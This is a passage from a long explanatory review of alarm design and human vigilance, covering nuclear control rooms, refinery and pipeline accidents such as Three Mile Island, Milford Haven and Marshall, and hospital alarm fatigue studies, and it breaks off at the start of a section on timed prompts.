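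The verdict is based only on what manufacturers have shown, so it doesn't settle what is technically possible. The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have pilot monitoring systems but did not explain how these would work, so nobody outside the companies could assess them. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), a commentary co-written by Ries Simons, an aviation doctor who worked on the 2024 report, raises similar doubts about monitoring sensors. *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* (Dharma, 2025) reports that in June 2025 EASA suspended its research on reduced crews until cockpit technology, including the monitoring of pilots' health, improves.

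## Alarms and monitoring in nuclear control rooms

Reactor operators, like airline pilots, work as a crew and depend mainly on condition alarms. During normal running, automatic controls keep the reactor's power, pressure and water levels steady, while the operators look for drift, test equipment and take readings. Davey explains in *Display Concepts for Maintaining Alarm State Overview During Unit Evolutions* that a plant has far too many measurements for people to check them all regularly. An alarm system therefore compares them with set limits, called setpoints.

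When a measurement passes its setpoint, a sound plays and, in older control rooms, a labelled tile lights up at a fixed place on the panel. Newer control rooms list the alarms on screens or show them on diagrams of the plant. Serious faults are so rare that operators check an alarm against other instruments before they accept it as real, according to O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators have time to check when alarms come one by one.

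### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a malfunction interrupted the water supply to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential inquiry, called the malfunction "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

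More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The President's Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A second inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, called the alarms "of little use" because so many were flashing, in almost random locations. O'Hara and colleagues recount that some important alarms were out of the operators' direct view and sounded the same as minor ones. A single button silenced every sound and stopped every light from flashing, so pressing it also removed the indication of which alarms were new. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room when the alarms began, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

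The operators needed to know that the valve was open, but no alarm indicated this directly. The valve's light on the panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close it, whether or not the valve moved. The gauges on the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel. Meanwhile, the water level rose in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators thought this meant the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The President's Commission found that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed this misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year earlier, but nobody had passed the warning to the companies that ran the plants.

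The commission blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment. The American Institute of Physics quotes its conclusion that inappropriate operator action was the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. The commission said that poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room all contributed to that action. It thought the room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. The firm that designed the plant had never systematically evaluated how well the room would work in an accident.

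An alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive than an operator can read and act on, explains only part of what went wrong. The operators were awake and trying to understand the plant, much like the Air France copilots thirty years later. With fewer alarms they might have found the leak sooner, but the valve's light would still have misled them.

### Experiments with fewer alarms

After the accident, designers looked for ways to remove unhelpful alarms automatically. Some are nuisance alarms, such as a low-pressure alarm during startup, when low pressure is normal. Others are redundant, such as a low-flow alarm when another alarm has already signaled that the pump has stopped.

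The early tests that O'Hara and colleagues review gave mixed results. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, students identified faults more accurately when researchers filtered the alarms, but the displays were static. In a later test with a working simulator, seven two-person crews did about equally well whether they saw all the alarms or only half. Across all the displays, the crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and filtering did not prevent this decline. A Japanese system that ranked alarms by colour helped nine crews notice a second malfunction sooner in three of four scenarios, but made no difference to how quickly they identified the first.

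O'Hara's team ran a larger experiment in the Halden simulator. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland each worked through 16 faults in a simulation based on their own plant. The faults ranged from a turbine shutdown to a ruptured steam generator tube. Each crew used eight combinations of alarm display and alarm processing, with one simple and one complex fault for each combination, which made 96 trials across the six crews.

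To isolate the effect of removing alarms, the researchers compared three levels of processing on the same display, which showed tiles for key alarms beside a list of messages.

| Alarms removed | Share left | Trials with this display | Operators who liked it best | Operators who liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Nuisance alarms | About 50% | 24 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
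| Nuisance and redundant alarms | About 25% | 24 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The operators' preference was nearly unanimous, but their performance hardly changed. Every crew detected and handled every fault. No alarm feature significantly affected an index of how closely the plant's measurements followed their ideal course. A separate score for the operators' actions varied somewhat with the alarm processing and display, and these effects depended mainly on how complex the fault was. The researchers interpreted them cautiously because they had run many statistical tests with a lenient threshold ($p < 0.1$), so some of the positive results were probably due to chance.

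O'Hara and colleagues think the small effect of removing alarms was real. Even the unfiltered versions were well designed, with colours for priority, and the operators had good diagrams and trend graphs they could rely on instead. When alarms filled the message list, many operators stopped reading it and used the tiles. One stopped using the alarm system once he had recognised the fault. Several said they noticed the reduction in alarms mainly after a disturbance.

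This account is plausible, but it limits how far the result applies to a control room like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators had far less to fall back on. The researchers suggest repeating part of the experiment in a conventional control room. The crews also knew that something would go wrong within a session of 30 to 45 minutes. The experiment therefore tested whether alert people could cope with many alarms, not whether months of nuisance alarms would slow their responses on an ordinary shift.

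The operators had reservations about removing alarms, too. They wanted to be able to call up the hidden ones, because after a reactor shutdown even expected alarms that require no action confirm that everything is happening in the right order. They also worried that complicated rules might hide something important, and one said he favoured the greatest reduction only if the logic was completely correct.

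Another Halden test used a system that let people accept a blinking alarm only after they had called up the diagram of the part of the plant it came from. The ten participants, only four of them operators, were better at choosing the right diagrams with this system than with conventional alarm tiles. They were not clearly better at detecting abnormal events or finding the measurement that was out of range. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of this requirement. Still, it suggests that forcing people to open the right display doesn't necessarily make them better at seeing what is wrong.

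### Reminders that operators make for themselves

In these experiments, researchers chose the alarms and operators responded to them. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied what operators do on ordinary shifts, when most of the plant is running normally. They observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants, one with almost entirely analogue instruments and one with somewhat more computer technology.

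The researchers found that a control room is rarely as uneventful as Mackworth's clock test, though designers often assume it is. Readings fluctuate, equipment is out for maintenance, and some alarms are on for reasons the crew already knows. The hard part is picking out the changes that matter. Roth concludes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task.

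Operators at both plants had developed ways to make it easier, which Roth calls "finishing the design":

- They removed or reduced meaningless changes, so that a new alarm would stand out.
- They made important information more conspicuous. An operator who needs to keep an eye on one chart recorder among dozens can leave its door open as a reminder.
- They created information that the designers had not provided, for example by adjusting an alarm's limit. An operator who is filling a tank can set the alarm to sound shortly before the tank is full, and do something else until then.

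The last of these turns a condition alarm into a personal reminder. It differs from a car's request to nudge the wheel because the operator knows why it is there and what to do when it sounds. It is also much more likely to be true. Suppose the event that the operator is waiting for has a 90% chance of happening in the period that the alarm covers. With the 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, the positive predictive value is

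$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 99.9\%$$

compared with about 9% for the rare danger in that example. The detector is no better, but the operator has pointed it at something that is about to happen. An operator therefore has little reason to discount such an alarm, and silencing it without thinking would defeat a purpose that the operator chose.

People can set these reminders only for events they have thought of, so the reminders would not have revealed the stuck valve at Three Mile Island to operators who believed it was shut. Setting one also requires the alertness that an engagement prompt is supposed to check. And a reminder can confuse a colleague. If one operator moves an alarm limit and the next shift doesn't know, they will misinterpret the alarm's silence. The Loviisa operators raised a similar objection to letting individuals choose how many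 alarms to suppress.

The field studies describe what skilled operators do but do not measure whether it reduces missed faults. The habits do appear to be common, though. In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) extended the research from the two older control rooms to examine the effect of newer technology. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes about 88 hours of observations of 11 operators in a more automated plant. These operators also kept their workload within what they could handle. But the computer-based room required them to know more about the interface, which suggests that designers can make this kind of adaptation harder.

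The practical lesson for alert designers is to let operators create their own temporary alarms and to show any changed limits to the whole crew. Self-set alarms could replace some timed prompts for people who are actively managing a process, but they do not protect against a crew that has stopped managing it.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987, the NRC received information that operators were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. Over at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, the Los Angeles Times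 reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Staff had also played video games and left the control room area unattended, according to NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

Condition alarms could not show whether the crew was asleep, because the panel looked the same either way as long as the reactor ran normally. Some of the staff may have counted on an alarm to wake them, though this is conjecture. That would have been a poor plan, because a crew that had just woken would have been groggy, and a flood of alarms like the one at Three Mile Island arrives within minutes.

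At Peach Bottom, an engagement prompt with a button would have caught the crew only if everyone was asleep, because anyone awake could have pressed the button for the others. A separate check for each person would have been stricter, but somebody would still have had to act on a missed response. On a ship, the watch alarm calls the captain, but at Peach Bottom the NRC found that supervisors and more senior managers had either known about the sleeping and condoned it or should have known and stopped it. Escalating alerts that ended with a call to the shift supervisor might therefore have accomplished nothing.

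*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, likewise distinguishes between an operator who nods off and what happened here, which it describes as a deliberate practice of sleeping on duty that management knew about and tolerated. In June 1985, an inspector from the regulator, the NRC, had seen a reactor operator sitting at the control panel during a night shift with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep.

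The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The company replaced managers, changed the shift rotation and bought less comfortable chairs, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. The new rotation at least addressed a likely cause of tiredness. The reactors stayed shut for about two years, a far more severe lockout than losing Autopilot for a week, and the shutdown cost the company roughly $250 million.

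In its order, the NRC wrote that operators "must give their full attention to the condition of the plant at all times." If that means uninterrupted watching, the vigilance research suggests nobody can do it for eight hours. The rule is easier to defend as a ban on sleeping and entertainment, and one experiment gives that ban some support.

### Four hours with a simulated reactor

In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people each monitor a simulated reactor for four hours. The participants were 23 years old on average, with no experience of nuclear plants and only 10 to 15 minutes of training. A single alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and they had to fix the problem by following a written procedure. Only half of them could use the internet, phones and books while they waited.

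| Alarm came after | Time left | Fixed it, no distractions | Fixed it, distractions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 150 minutes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 2.5 hours | 90 minutes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Overall, 14 of the 18 people without distractions succeeded, compared with 8 of the 18 with distractions ($p = 0.046$). The comparison is fair because both groups had the same time limits. The result supports keeping entertainment out of control rooms, although a larger group could easily give a different figure.

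The success rate also fell from 92% for the earliest alarm to 58% and then 33% for the latest. This looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but people with later alarms also had less time to finish. The 22 people who succeeded took an average of 51.2 minutes. The four in the last group can have taken no more than 30 minutes each, so the other 18 must have averaged at least

$$\frac{22 \times 51.2 - 4 \times 30}{18} \approx 56\ \text{minutes}$$

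Most people in the last group would therefore probably have run out of time even if they had been fully alert. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the last group but argue that one extra hour of waiting was enough to reduce success in the middle group. The time limit could also have affected that group, because successful participants who had distractions averaged 68 minutes and anyone slower than 90 would have failed. The experiment also measured how long people took to solve the problem rather than how soon they noticed the alarm, so confusing procedures may have mattered more than attention.

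The video recordings provide the most direct evidence on engagement prompts. Participants had to answer a supervisor's question on the main screen every 20 minutes. Every 30 minutes they had to copy readings from one screen to another, as operators do at several commercial reactors. They still spent 44% of their time attending to something completely unrelated to the task. Those without phones or books often looked around the laboratory. The experiment had no group without the questions and readings, so participants might have been even less attentive without them. But these tasks did not keep people watching in between, much as Bainbridge said of the written log.

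How much participants had watched the main screen before the alarm did not predict how well they handled the alarm. Earlier inattention may matter little when the alarm is loud enough and there is a written procedure. It matters more when operators have to notice a fault that has triggered no alarm, but this experiment did not test that.

*Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado, 2016) compared detecting changes with checking instruments and carrying out responses during a simulated emergency procedure. Detection imposed more workload and distress than the other tasks, so watching can be tiring even when it involves little visible activity. The physiological measurements suggested that several processes were changing over time, and people differed consistently in how they responded.

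Those differences are a problem for systems that would monitor the operator as well as the plant. Gaber, Ren and Gabbar, in *Electroencephalogram-Based Human Performance Analysis for Improved Small Modular Reactor Operation*, propose recording brain activity to track operators' mental state in real time. These recordings might reveal drowsiness long before an operator misses a button press. But one threshold may not suit every operator, and an alert operator can still be watching the wrong panel. At Peach Bottom, a warning would also have helped only if someone there had wanted it.

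Operators in newer control rooms must also notice when the automation's own information has become unreliable. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) develops guidance for the NRC on how such failures affect operators. Digital systems now monitor equipment, diagnose faults and predict failures, so a crew can lose several kinds of help at once when one system degrades. Checking an alarm against a second display doesn't help if both depend on the same failed sensor.

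## Alarm load in process plants, pipelines and hospital wards

An operator at a refinery or chemical plant may be responsible for thousands of conditions that can each trigger an alarm. After accidents in which operators missed or misread alarms, engineers wrote standards that limit how many one person should receive. The best measurements of how too many alarms affect people come from hospitals. In one study, nurses took two to three times as long to respond to a patient whose monitor had recently given many alarms that needed no action, although the study could not establish why.

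### What counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

Three documents set out most of the rules for industrial alarms. EEMUA 191 is a British guide first published in 1999 by an association of companies that run industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009. IEC 62682, an international standard from 2014, closely follows it.

All three require an alarm to signal something abnormal that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that a pump has started as planned is therefore not an alarm, even if it is useful. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies a similar test in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, which says operators need time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse.

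Many existing alarms would fail this test. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform whose control system had more than 10,000 alarms. Each alarm on an old panel needed its own wiring and a labelled tile, but an engineer can add one to a computer-based system by filling in a box, so little discourages unnecessary alarms.

Engineers give each alarm a priority based on how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. A common target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms have high priority, the label doesn't help the operator choose between them.

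ISA-18.2 also gives targets for the number of alarms that reach one operator:

| Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Average rate that is very likely to be acceptable | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
| Highest average rate that is manageable | About 2 every 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |

Plants have several ways to reduce nuisance alarms without deleting them:

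- **A delay** keeps the alarm quiet until the reading has been out of range for some seconds.
- **A deadband** stops an alarm from switching on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. A tank alarm that sounds at 80% full, for example, might not clear until the level falls to 78%.
- **Suppression by design** hides meaningless alarms automatically, as in the Halden experiments.
- **Shelving** lets an operator silence an alarm for a limited time. The alarm comes back by itself, and the system keeps a list of shelved alarms that the next shift can check.

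The shelving list deals with a problem from nuclear control rooms, where one operator could change an alarm limit without the next shift knowing. But all four methods can hide or delay a true alarm.

### Milford Haven: an alarm every 2.4 seconds

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 strongly influenced the standards. It injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant about five hours earlier. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

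In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. On average, one came every

$$\frac{11 \times 60}{275} = 2.4\ \text{s}$$

If the operators had divided the alarms equally, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm to read it, work out its cause and respond. The alarm rate was 25 times the threshold that ISA-18.2 later set for an alarm flood.

HSE found that the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. OE Digital explains that in alarm floods like this, operators effectively abandon the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them.

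The alarm flood in the last 11 minutes cannot explain the whole accident, because the operators had already struggled with the plant for most of five hours. The wrong valve indication would have misled them even in a quiet control room, and a similar one misled operators at Three Mile Island. Fewer alarms might still have helped them see that the problem was getting worse.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three of HSE's recommendations: operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and the plant's safety should not ultimately depend on anyone responding to an alarm. The last matters most because it protects the plant even when the other two fail. Automatic train stops likewise don't depend on anyone responding to an alarm.

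### Where the targets come from

HSE commissioned a survey to find out how common such problems were. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) describe it in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* as a study of best practice in designing and managing alarm systems. In *Alarming performance*, a later article on the results, they write that poor alarm systems can cause operators to miss critical events and had contributed to several major accidents (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998). According to Human Factors 101, the full report for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable. EEMUA 191 drew on this work.

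A survey can show that operators receive too many alarms, but not the alarm rate at which they start to make mistakes. The numerical targets rest mainly on industrial experience and judgement. ISA-18.2 states that its figures are approximate and that the right number depends on the process, the operator's skill and the displays. Norway's guidance, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm systems design*, has closer links to research because the institute that runs the Halden simulator wrote it. The document says it draws on both research and best practice in several industries.

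In the Halden experiment, removing most of the alarms hardly changed how well crews handled faults, which gives the targets little direct support. But the crews were alert and well equipped, so the result may not apply to a tired operator with poor screens.

The flood threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is plausible because it leaves one minute for each alarm, which is not long to check another instrument and act. But counting alarms doesn't measure how much work each one requires. Ten alarms caused by one failed pump may need only one response, and a single ambiguous alarm can keep control room operators busy all night.

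### Marshall: true alarms and a harmless explanation

An Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. Staff in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and started the line twice in that time. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped, 81% of it during the two startups. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

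| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptured during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appeared almost at once |
| By 6:03 p.m. | At least eight more alarms came, including a severe leak alarm |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst told the operator that the cause was column separation |
| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | A new shift started the line, got repeated leak alarms and shut it down |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The same shift tried again, with the same result |
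| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker reported oil on the ground |

Column separation is a bubble of vapour in a pipeline that isn't full of liquid. It can set off a leak alarm, because the software compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, and oil that is filling a gap doesn't come out at the other end. Operators correct column separation by pumping in more oil, which is the worst response to a rupture.

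The operator received at least 11 alarms in the first five minutes, enough to count as a flood under ISA-18.2. All of them were signs of the rupture, so nuisance alarms were not hiding an important one. Enbridge's procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls after three or more such signs. But the line was already shutting down, so the operator had another explanation for the low pressure.

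The leak alarm then cleared by itself because it depended on a flow of oil, which had stopped. Both operators present told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm cleared. The stall warning on Air France 447 was similarly misleading when it stopped sounding during the stall.

The staff had also learned to discount leak alarms. Few of them had dealt with a rupture, but leak alarms were fairly common when a pipeline was starting or stopping, and analysts often attributed them to column separation or faulty pressure readings. The NTSB calls it "natural" that they did so again. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, except that the staff didn't ignore the alarms but discussed them for hours and kept reaching the same wrong conclusion.

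Better use of the records could have corrected the error. Leak alarms had been rare on this line, and the land around Marshall was too flat for column separation to be likely. During the first startup, the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal downstream had received only 71,062 gallons. He told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking, and after the second attempt he said, "Something about this feels wrong."

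His doubts did not change the decision, although the problem had reached more senior people. The operator had consulted the analyst and the shift leads, and a shift lead had called a supervisor. Escalating an alert works on a ship because the captain can look at the situation afresh, but at Enbridge everyone relied on the analyst's explanation that the leak alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This argument was circular, because the main reason to suspect column separation was the alarm itself.

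Enbridge did have a rule that could have limited the damage without a correct diagnosis. Staff had to shut down a pipeline if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. They broke this rule during both startups, the first time with the help of an unapproved draft procedure, and one operator said that they had become used to exceeding the limit. The two startups released about 683,000 gallons in 91 minutes. At that average rate, obeying the rule the first time and then leaving the line off would have limited the additional spill to

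$$683{,}000 \times \frac{10}{91} \approx 75{,}000\ \text{gallons}$$

The true figure would probably have been lower, since the operator started more pumps as he went on. An automatic shutdown would have been a stronger fallback, because it would have happened even if people had convinced themselves it was unnecessary.

The staff also took the lack of phone calls as reassurance. A regional manager said that if the pipe had ruptured, somebody would have noticed and smelled it. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but nobody passed the calls on to Enbridge, and the control centre staff didn't phone anyone in Marshall to ask.

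### How needless alarms affect nurses

Hospital studies can compare how staff respond after many needless alarms with how they respond after few, which accident reports cannot do. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues made this comparison in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, for a total of 210 hours. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward.

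The researchers classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about the patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward were not actionable. Many of these were still correct. In intensive care, three-quarters of all alarms about the patients' condition were accurate.

The team then measured how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

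| Needless alarms in the previous 2 hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Intensive care: observed median | Ward: modelled response | Ward: observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

In the statistical model, nurses in intensive care took three times as long to respond after 80 or more needless alarms as after fewer than 30, and nurses on the ward took twice as long. In the raw ward data, the median response time was lowest in the group with the most needless alarms, and the slowing appears among the slowest responses. Nurses answered 90% of alarms within 25 minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms, and within 64 minutes in the group with the most. The top groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58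 on the ward, and in both places the difference between the middle and top groups could be due to chance.

Eighty alarms in two hours is fewer than seven every ten minutes, which would not count as a flood in a refinery. The middle group starts at 2.5 every ten minutes, only slightly above the highest manageable average under ISA-18.2. If the alarms really cause the slowing, it begins at rates that many control room staff would regard as ordinary.

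The study cannot show that the alarms caused the slower responses. A child whose monitor sounds constantly may be sicker or more restless, and the nurse may be busier. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also counted alarms from the same patient, so a nurse may have learned that this child's sensor was loose, which would not necessarily slow the nurse's response to other alarms.

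The filming is a smaller problem. Four of the 36 nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras, which would make the measured delays shorter than usual. The finding also has some support from a study of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, which Bonafide and colleagues cite. In that study, nurses took significantly longer to respond to the quarter of patients with the most low-oxygen alarms.

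### Slow responses to the right alarms

Taking ten minutes to answer an alarm that needs no action does no harm. In a later and larger study at the same hospital, which covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours, nurses responded to alarms that needed action in less than a minute on average. The average for all alarms was seven minutes according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, and over ten according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary by AHRQ, a US government health agency.

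The hospital's researchers think the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. The nurses could draw on their knowledge of the patients, and they responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. The air traffic controllers who kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones also had their own knowledge of the situation. However, AHRQ notes that fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable, so the reassuring average covers few cases and could hide an occasional dangerous delay.

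Nurses in the study also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, which could be alarm fatigue or ordinary tiredness. Those with less than a year's experience responded faster, perhaps because the others had become habituated to alarms or because new nurses could not yet tell which alarms could wait. Nurses were slower when a relative was at the bedside, probably because they expected the relative to call them if something was wrong.

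### Reminders that doctors have already dismissed

Electronic patient records show doctors written alerts and log every response, which gives researchers far larger samples than filming does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a blood test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

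A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations, overload and habituation. Overloaded clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they receive more alerts overall or more uninformative ones. Habituation should lead clinicians to accept a new reminder less and less often in the months after its introduction.

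The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval: 18% to 40%). This is a relative reduction, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

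These figures compare clinicians with one another and do not track what happened when a clinician's reminders increased. Low acceptance could also lead to more reminders and more repeats, because a clinician who dismisses a reminder will probably see it again at the next visit, while one who accepts it and orders the test has dealt with it. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which also fits poorly with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this. If so, unmeasured differences could affect the main results too.

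Repeating an alert seldom changed a clinician's mind. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed 88% of its repeats. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%. Many of these dismissals were probably right, because the clinician had information that the software lacked. The study had no data on which dismissals were mistakes, so it cannot show that dismissing alerts harmed patients.

The evidence against habituation is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, and just one, for flu vaccination in older patients, became steadily less effective, probably because the flu season was ending. But the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before these six appeared. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about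 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Not all studies find an effect of alert volume, either. A review cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts, and that the share overridden was unrelated to the number of alerts across studies. Perhaps the mix of alerts matters more than the total, since a hospital with few alerts can still have a high override rate if those alerts are useless.

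### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

Removing alarms and measuring what changes is a better test than comparing busy and quiet patients. It is easy to misread the results, though. When one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, the share that its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, in a study by Simpao and colleagues that Ancker and colleagues cite as support for the overload explanation. But the fall could have happened without any pharmacist paying more attention. Suppose that there were 1,000 alerts and pharmacists overrode 930. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they had always overridden, the new rate would be

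$$\frac{930 - 500}{1000 - 500} = 86\%$$

with exactly the same 70 alerts accepted as before. The programme would still have spared the pharmacists 500 interruptions, which is worth having. But to show that they had become more attentive, researchers would need to compare responses to the alerts that were in use both before and after the change. An override rate also doesn't show whether fewer patients received a harmful combination of drugs.

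A short delay before sounding could prevent most bedside monitor alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, recorded 565,413 alarms from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented about 490,000 alarms, but it would also have made every remaining alarm half a minute late, including any for a baby who had stopped breathing. The study did not test such a delay.

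Training is another option. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on handling them. They responded effectively, by checking the cause and then acting or telling a doctor, to 39% of alarms before and 47% after. They still silenced, ignored or answered late more than half of the alarms. The comparison also cannot separate the manual's effect from that of other changes on the wards.

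Some hospitals have gone further and switched alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wireless sensors that patients wear on the ward, found 48 studies of alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some of the 48 studies, staff had disabled or avoided alarms because they had found earlier ones so tiring. Disabling alarms ends the interruptions, but somebody then has to check the readings to notice a patient getting worse.

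Designers of drug alerts are trying to be more selective. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes three methods: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts according to how each prescriber responds. Each has proved feasible at single hospitals. The last is risky because software that learns from a doctor's dismissals could hide alerts the doctor was wrong to dismiss.

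Finding out whether fewer alarms make patients safer would take a large trial. During the first Philadelphia study's 20 filming sessions on the ward, only about 14 of the 1,431 alarms about patients' condition were actionable. At that rate, researchers would need more than 400 sessions to observe 300 actionable alarms.

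## Timed prompts in long, quiet monitoring tasks

Someone who supervises a military drone may spend most of a 12-hour shift watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. Alarms that sound only when something is wrong do nothing for that person's attention the rest of the time. A designer can instead prompt the operator at set times or occasionally hand over some real work. Researchers at MIT tried timed prompts in four-hour sessions and found no overall benefit, but their participants were already so attentive that there was little to improve. The evidence for real work is somewhat better. In a flight simulation, people caught more of an automated system's failures after doing its job by hand for ten minutes.

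### Requests every 10, 20 or 30 minutes

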